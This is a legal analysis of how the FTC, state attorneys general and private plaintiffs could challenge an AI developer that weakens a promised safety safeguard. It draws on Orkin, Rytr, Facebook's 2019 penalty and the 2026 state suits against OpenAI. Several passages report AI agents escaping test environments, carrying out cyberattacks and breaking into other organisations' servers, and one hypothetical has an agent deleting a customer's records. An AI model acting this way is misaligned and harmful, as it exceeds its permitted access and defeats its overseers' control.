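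The offer would have to reach everyone affected. Orkin reversed the increase for about 21,500 customers, including roughly 16,000 who had signed up in 1968, when its advertising said the fee "never increases". But Orkin did not directly tell customers about this option unless they complained, and the FTC gave the reversals no weight. A developer that kept the filter on for the few businesses that objected, without telling the others they could ask, would have the same problem.

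Customers also have to understand the danger they are expected to avoid. International Harvester argued that farmers could have prevented the accidents by not opening the fuel cap on a hot tractor, as their manuals advised. The FTC replied that the farmers did not know burning petrol might shoot out, so they had little reason to take the advice seriously. Likewise, a developer can't expect customers to protect themselves if it announces a revised threshold in technical language without explaining which danger has increased.

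### Injury to people who are not customers

The people most at risk from a weaker biological weapons filter may never have used the model. The statute refers to injury to "consumers", a broader group than a company's customers. The term includes small businesses, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FTC Summary Judgment in Case Involving Hidden Fees*, so at least the smaller of the 40,000 businesses would qualify. It is much less clear that the term includes a stranger whom an attacker harms with the model's help.

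The FTC has sometimes counted harm to people who bought nothing as consumer injury. Its 1980 statement cites a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that could let small children get them.

| Case | People hurt or at risk | Their connection to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | Small children | The company's free samples might reach them |
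| International Harvester | Tractor operators | They used the product, whether or not they had bought it |
| LabMD | Patients | LabMD served their doctors and held their data |
| Biological attack using an AI model | Potentially anyone | Often none |

In the three real cases, the company's product or records directly exposed people to harm. An AI company's link to the victims of a biological attack would be less direct, because an attacker would first have to get useful help from the model, then make the weapon and release it.

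The purpose of the unfairness rule also counts against including them. In International Harvester, the FTC explained that requiring an injury consumers could not avoid keeps the law "focused on the economic issues that are its proper concern". The agency said it generally tries to help people make their own choices in the market rather than bring about particular social outcomes. Protecting the public from biological weapons looks more like a social outcome than a consumer choice.

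The FTC took a similar view of aerosol sprays in the 1970s. It refused a request to require fuller disclosure of their propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more relevant expertise were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons. The concern was damage to the ozone layer, which protects everyone, whether or not they buy aerosols. A court might think that legislatures and specialist agencies should also handle dangerous AI capabilities.

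An FTC lawyer could reply that any large attack would probably kill some of the developer's own users. But those users would be in danger because of where they lived, not because of what they had bought. If that kind of harm counted as consumer injury, the FTC could treat almost any threat to public safety as one.

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury it causes. This is easier to show for people who are not customers of the AI company than for customers, because they have no contract to end. But the FTC would first have to persuade a court that these people are consumers.

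The FTC would have an easier case if the weakened safeguard also protected customers. Suppose a developer promises to monitor its AI agents for attempts to break into computer systems, then reduces the monitoring for business customers that have already given the agents access to their files. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer has suffered an ordinary financial loss. The FTC would not have to decide whether harm to people who aren't customers counts, or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

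### Benefits of revising the policy

Orkin's customers paid more for the same service, so no benefit offset their loss. A developer that weakened a safety policy could usually point to some benefit. A looser filter might stop blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions, and the customers who have asked Anthropic for exemptions would presumably welcome that change. Dropping an ineffective safeguard could lower prices or free staff to build a better one.

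The statute counts benefits "to consumers or to competition". A developer's savings would not obviously qualify if the developer kept them as profit. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone might make the world less safe is also hard to fit within that wording, because it is mainly about a benefit to the public. If a developer argues that danger to strangers is not a consumer injury, it can hardly count the safety of strangers as a consumer benefit.

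The FTC also considers the burdens its remedy would place on society. Its 1980 statement lists "reduced incentives to innovation" among them, so a developer could argue here that liability would lead companies to promise less.

The relevant benefits are those of applying the change to existing customers, which may be much smaller than the benefits of revising the policy as a whole. If a developer can keep a filter on for existing customers alone, it could drop the filter for new customers and get most of the benefits without breaking its promise to anyone. It would have a better argument for weakening a safeguard that all customers share, because it couldn't weaken that safeguard for new customers alone.

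When a practice's benefits and injuries are nearly equal, the type of injury matters. The FTC said in International Harvester that it gives consumers the benefit of the doubt when physical safety is at stake, but that it would not impose millions of dollars in costs to prevent a bruised elbow.

### The Rytr reversal

The current FTC has taken a much narrower view of possible future harm than the Commission did in LabMD. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of helping people produce fake product reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. That December, the Commission approved a consent order banning Rytr from offering a tool for writing reviews. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

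Ferguson had become chairman by the time the FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the cancellation was the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, published that July, the FTC was to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons for setting aside the order against Rytr. The FTC had accused Rytr of supplying the means for others to deceive consumers, but had not alleged that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers were using the reviews unlawfully. Ferguson argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, printers and anything else someone might use to produce a false advertisement.

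The unfairness charge failed because the complaint did not contain enough facts to show that Rytr's service caused substantial injury or was likely to. It also failed because the complaint dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence, even though the tool could help an honest customer draft a review. The FTC added that consumers generally benefit from new tools, although almost all tools have illegal uses.

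Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the Rytr decision as an attempt to rule out cases that rely mainly on "speculative downstream misuse". This is a fair reading, and it would be a serious problem for a complaint about weakening a biological weapons filter. In both cases, the harm depends on what someone else might do with the model's output. Fake reviews are also far more common than biological attacks, so if the FTC thought injury from Rytr's tool was too uncertain, it would probably demand strong evidence of a much rarer danger.

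The Rytr case differs, however, because the FTC had not accused the company of breaking a promise to its customers. The 40,000 businesses bought a model with a filter, and if they have to pay for a replacement, they lose money even if no one attempts an attack. The FTC also faulted the Rytr complaint for lacking facts of the kind that a developer's internal tests might supply. If the tests showed that the model gave novices substantial help with a weapon once the filter was off, the danger would be less speculative, although an attack might still be unlikely.

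The Rytr decision makes it harder for the FTC to reuse its theory from 1Health, where the company had not yet used its new terms. A developer that had deleted a promise but left its filter running could argue that nobody had lost anything yet. The current FTC might well agree and wait to act until the developer switched the filter off.

No court reviewed the Rytr decision, because Rytr consented to the cancellation. Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only commissioners when the FTC issued it, and later commissioners could return to the agency's view of injury in LabMD. For now, the FTC is more likely to act on losses existing customers have already suffered than on harm an attacker might cause.

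## Who could enforce such a limit, and with what penalties

If the FTC accused a developer of unfairly weakening its safety policy, it would cite Gateway, Facebook and 1Health. The developer would correctly answer that all three cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies that signed them. The order against Gateway stopped it from renting out old addresses, but a rival that did the same thing the next day would not have violated the order.

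### The legal weight of a settlement

Courts are wary of treating settlements as precedent. In a 1961 antitrust case against the chemical company du Pont, the US Supreme Court wrote that consent decrees "cannot be persuasively cited in a litigation context", because parties negotiate them in such different circumstances.

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the FTC's privacy settlements nonetheless work much like common law, which judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders and tends to charge similar conduct in similar ways. Privacy lawyers study these documents and advise clients to avoid conduct that led to earlier complaints, so companies change their behaviour much as they would after a court ruling. Over time, the FTC has also moved from enforcing the exact words of privacy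 promises to expecting some basic protections, the way judges extend a doctrine.

The account of how companies behave is convincing. Twenty years after Gateway gave up $4,608, Crowell & Moring was still citing the case when it told clients not to apply privacy changes retroactively.

Critics object to comparing the FTC's settlements with common law. Justin Hurwitz, in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), argued that the settlements lack the features that give common law its legitimacy, such as a real contest between two sides before an independent judge. The FTC chooses the case, writes the complaint and negotiates the settlement. A company may settle because a trial would cost more than the order, even if it thinks the FTC has misread the law.

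In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), which the FTC brought after hackers stole the payment details of hundreds of thousands of hotel guests, Wyndham argued that it had no fair warning of what Section 5 required. A federal appeals court agreed that earlier consent orders were "of little use" as warning, since companies sign them without admitting liability and the orders mostly set out what one company must do in future. But the court thought the FTC's complaints helped, because they showed companies which practices the commissioners considered unfair.

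On that reasoning, a company that rewrites its privacy policy can hardly claim surprise if the FTC objects, but an AI developer that rewrites its safety policy could do so much more credibly, because none of the three privacy complaints mentions anything like a safety policy.

Solove and Hartzog are therefore the better guide to how a cautious company will act, but a judge is more likely to agree with their critics. Which matters more depends on whether the developer settles. A company about to go public has a strong reason to end an investigation quickly. But an FTC order usually lasts 20 years and exposes the company to large penalties throughout, so a developer with enough money might prefer to fight.

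### What the FTC can do about a first violation

The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can if the company broke one of the FTC's specific rules, but no such rule covers safety policies. Gateway and 1Health paid money as part of their settlements.

The FTC usually orders the company to stop. It could order the developer that switched off its biological weapons filter to restore the filter for the customers who signed up in May. It could also require the developer to get those customers' consent before weakening any other safeguard it had promised them.

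The order might come too late. Orkin raised its fees in 1980, the FTC ruled in 1986, and the company ran out of appeals in 1989. In that time, every twelve-month contract would expire and the developer would probably have retired the model. The FTC can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction to keep the filter running while the case proceeds, but it would have to persuade a judge early that its untested theory was likely to succeed.

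Refunds have become harder to get. For decades, the FTC went directly to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions, and judges often ordered companies to repay customers as well. The FTC had won about $1.27 billion this way from a payday lender, Scott Tucker, and his companies, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such payments. The court accepted that the FTC could still seek money by other routes.

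Section 19, the main remaining route, has two stages when the company has not broken a specific rule. The FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative process. It must then sue in court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

This second requirement makes the developer's state of mind, or at least what it should have known, much more important. Orkin's good faith was no defence to the charge of unfairness. But a developer that announced its change openly, gave its reasons and relied on a clause reserving the right to amend could plausibly argue that it had not acted dishonestly. It might then have to restore the filter but not refund anyone.

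The FTC has one way to seek penalties for a company's first violation, which is to rely on an earlier order against someone else. If the FTC has already found a practice unlawful in a contested case, it can seek penalties from another company that knowingly does the same thing. In 2021, it warned more than 700 companies that it could use this power against fake reviews and misleading endorsements.

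Congress excluded consent orders from this provision, so the FTC could not rely on the Gateway, Facebook or 1Health orders. It could try to use Orkin, a contested case, but the developer would reply that removing a filter is not the same practice as raising a pest-control fee, and a court would probably agree.

### Penalties for breaking an order

Once a company is under an order, the FTC can seek civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately.

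Suppose that the developer accepts an order and later misleads all 40,000 business customers about another safeguard. If a court counted one violation per customer, the maximum would be:

40,000 × $53,088 = about $2.1 billion

A court could order far less, and the parties would argue over how to count the violations. Still, a company that paid nothing the first time could face a very large penalty the second time.

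Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC cost it no money, but in July 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement order. According to the FTC, this was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty anywhere in the world. It was also about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes how Facebook broke the order. Users could limit their posts to friends, but apps those friends used could still collect the information. Around the time of the 2012 settlement, Facebook added a warning about this to its main privacy page. About four months after the order took effect, it removed the warning while the sharing continued. In 2014, it announced it would end the practice, but privately let dozens of app makers continue after the deadline, some until June 2018.

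The government alleged that tens of millions of Americans had relied on these deceptive settings. It also alleged that Facebook should have known it was violating the order, because the FTC had called "the very same conduct" deceptive in the first count of its original complaint.

That count was about misleading privacy settings, and the FTC's charge about retroactive changes was separate. The $5 billion penalty is therefore good evidence of what it costs to break an FTC order, but it was not for changing a privacy policy retroactively.

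The FTC's 2019 settlement also required Facebook to have an independent privacy committee on its board, a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, and an outside assessor who could not rely mainly on management's statements. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify Facebook's compliance with its privacy programme every quarter, and could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

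An order like this could affect an AI developer more than a fine would. The companies that signed the September 2026 accord voluntarily agreed to outside auditors and board committees, and an FTC order could make similar arrangements compulsory for one developer for 20 years. Two of the five commissioners dissented from the Facebook settlement because they thought it was too lenient.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

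The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident did not prompt it.

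The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR doesn't sell a chatbot, so the FTC may mainly want its records, which could show whether developers did the testing they told the public about.

In October, the FTC demanded documents, including marketing materials, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and then testimony from Anthropic executives. None of the reports on these steps mentions changes to safety policies. The closest is a request for documents on "safeguarding practices", which *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) attributes to a person familiar with the matter. Such documents could easily include old versions of a safety policy and internal discussions about replacing them, which investigators could then compare with marketing materials from the same period. This is a guess about how they might use the documents, and the FTC has not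 published the demands.

Based on what is known, the inquiry appears to be an ordinary one into whether the companies misled customers about safety or failed to protect them. The FTC could bring that case without deciding whether a developer may rewrite its promises. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint against either company.

The FTC plans to send demands to more AI organisations. In *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe* (Curi, 2026), an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but did not name them. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

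### Florida's suit against OpenAI

States have moved faster than the FTC. Most have consumer protection laws, many of which closely resemble Section 5, and their attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. In Florida's complaint, the state accuses them of five kinds of deception:

- telling the public that ChatGPT is safe and that safety is central to OpenAI's mission
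- claiming that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks, while knowing that it often gives false or dangerous information
- making ChatGPT appear to have human characteristics
- claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, while undermining safety in pursuit of profit
- failing to warn of its dangers.

The accusation about testing is the most relevant to safety policies, because Florida supports it partly with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's 2024 launch to beat Google by a day, replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida also says the framework required extensive evaluation by specialists and outside auditors "for high-risk systems". OpenAI could answer that this requirement did not apply, because it had rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium.

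Florida also cites a pledge OpenAI made outside the framework, to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to stop advanced AI from turning against people. According to the complaint, the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

Florida accuses OpenAI of breaking these commitments while they were in force. It does not list the later rewrite of the framework among the unfair or deceptive practices it alleges. Still, the suit shows that a state is willing to use a safety policy as evidence in a consumer protection case.

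Two features of Florida law could make such a case easier to win than one under Section 5. The first is its definition of unfairness. Florida cites a state Supreme Court decision under which a practice can be unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical or "substantially injurious to consumers". The complaint also alleges all three parts of the federal test, probably because some Florida courts have applied it. Florida claims that neither consumers nor "innocent bystanders" could avoid the harm from ChatGPT, and it has added negligence claims, which do not require a purchase. Negligence law often protects strangers, whose injuries a federal court might refuse to count under Section 5.

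Florida can also seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, while the FTC could not ordinarily obtain any penalty at that stage. Florida treats a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If 2,000 of the developer's 40,000 business customers were in Florida and a court counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $20 million.

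Florida law also requires judges to give "great weight" to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. The privacy settlements could therefore influence a Florida court more than a federal one. But the FTC's decision to cancel the Rytr order could also have more influence there, which would help the developer.

On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems broke into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block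 ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the suit and the motion as under deliberation.

### The suits of 14 October

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separate suits in their own courts, so eight judges could reach different conclusions about similar claims.

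The main alleged deception is again the claim that ChatGPT is safe. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI makes this claim while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported Arizona's allegation that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reported an accusation about AI agents that hack.

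OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The suits were still at an early stage in December. As reported, they concern what ChatGPT does to its users and what OpenAI told them about it, and do not challenge any change to a safety policy.

Other states, including Pennsylvania, joined a coalition of attorneys general that demanded transparency from OpenAI after its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition faulted how OpenAI had tested and deployed the model, which is closer to the subject of a safety policy than a chatbot's conversations with teenagers.

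State cases can be very expensive. Levy reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety. That is more than three times what Facebook paid the FTC in 2019.

State consumer laws still have some of the same limits as Section 5. Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) found, in discussing AI in lending in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, that general state laws against unfair and deceptive practices usually operate after the fact and do not require companies to reduce risks in advance. A state would find it much easier to sue over a teenager's death than over the deletion of a safety promise if no one had yet been hurt.

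### Private suits

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer cannot sue under it. Private plaintiffs have to use contract law, state consumer laws or other claims.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

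The nonprofits apparently cite those warnings to show that the companies understood the danger, not as examples of misleading statements. They reportedly argue that the development itself is unfair, so their argument would not depend on whether a company had kept or changed its safety policy.

An organisation suing under California's unfair competition law must also show, like any private plaintiff, that it lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. The costs of preparing the lawsuit do not count. Public Citizen has a plausible argument if it diverted staff to work on AI risks before it decided to sue.

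The same ruling could help a nonprofit challenge a weakened safety policy. A group that tracks developers' commitments might be able to show that it spent money investigating a change. It could seek an injunction, but not the civil penalties available to public prosecutors.

| Who sues | Law | Possible result of a first violation |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Section 5 | An order; refunds if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
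| Florida's attorney general | State consumer law | An injunction, damages and up to $10,000 per wilful violation |
| Private plaintiff in California | Unfair competition law | An injunction, and repayment of money the company took from the plaintiff |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation of its disclosure duties |

### The risk of selective enforcement

With so many possible enforcers, a developer has reason to worry about being singled out. Anthropic warned in its share offering documents that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi writes that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm this.

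The evidence is mixed. Companies selling shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand as Anthropic, and both companies had reported incidents that gave the FTC an ordinary reason to investigate them first. The states have sued OpenAI but not Anthropic.

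It is more troubling that President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and that Ferguson, the chairman, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force. In October, the force responded to what Curi reports as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Ferguson therefore leads the FTC's investigation and also helps to lead the administration's response to the same companies.

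Politics may influence the states too. Seven of the eight that sued on 14 October have Republican attorneys general, whereas 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. OpenAI said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". But the eighth state, Arizona, has a Democratic attorney general, and the states allege that ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, which would be a good reason to start with OpenAI.

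A developer could not defeat a valid case merely by pointing out that its rivals did the same thing. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a maker of car parts asked to delay an FTC order until its competitors faced similar ones. The Supreme Court left the decision on whether to delay to the FTC, unless the agency had clearly abused its discretion.

Evidence of bias is more useful to a developer. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), an appeals court threw out an FTC decision because the chairman had given a speech suggesting he had already made up his mind. If Ferguson publicly accused a developer of fraud and then voted on its case, the developer would probably cite this ruling. A company can also challenge an investigation that punishes it for its speech. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to the advocacy group Media Matters, finding that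 the demand was probably retaliation. The FTC appealed.

These protections would do little to change the rule's bias against developers that make the most specific promises. Anthropic publishes its old policies and a record of its changes, so an investigator could identify possible violations from its website.

The FTC could reduce the risk of choosing targets for political reasons by announcing in advance which changes it would challenge. For example, it could limit itself to cases in which a developer promised a specific safeguard for a model, sold the model while the promise was in force, and then removed the safeguard for customers who had already paid. This limit would exclude most of the changes that developers have made so far.
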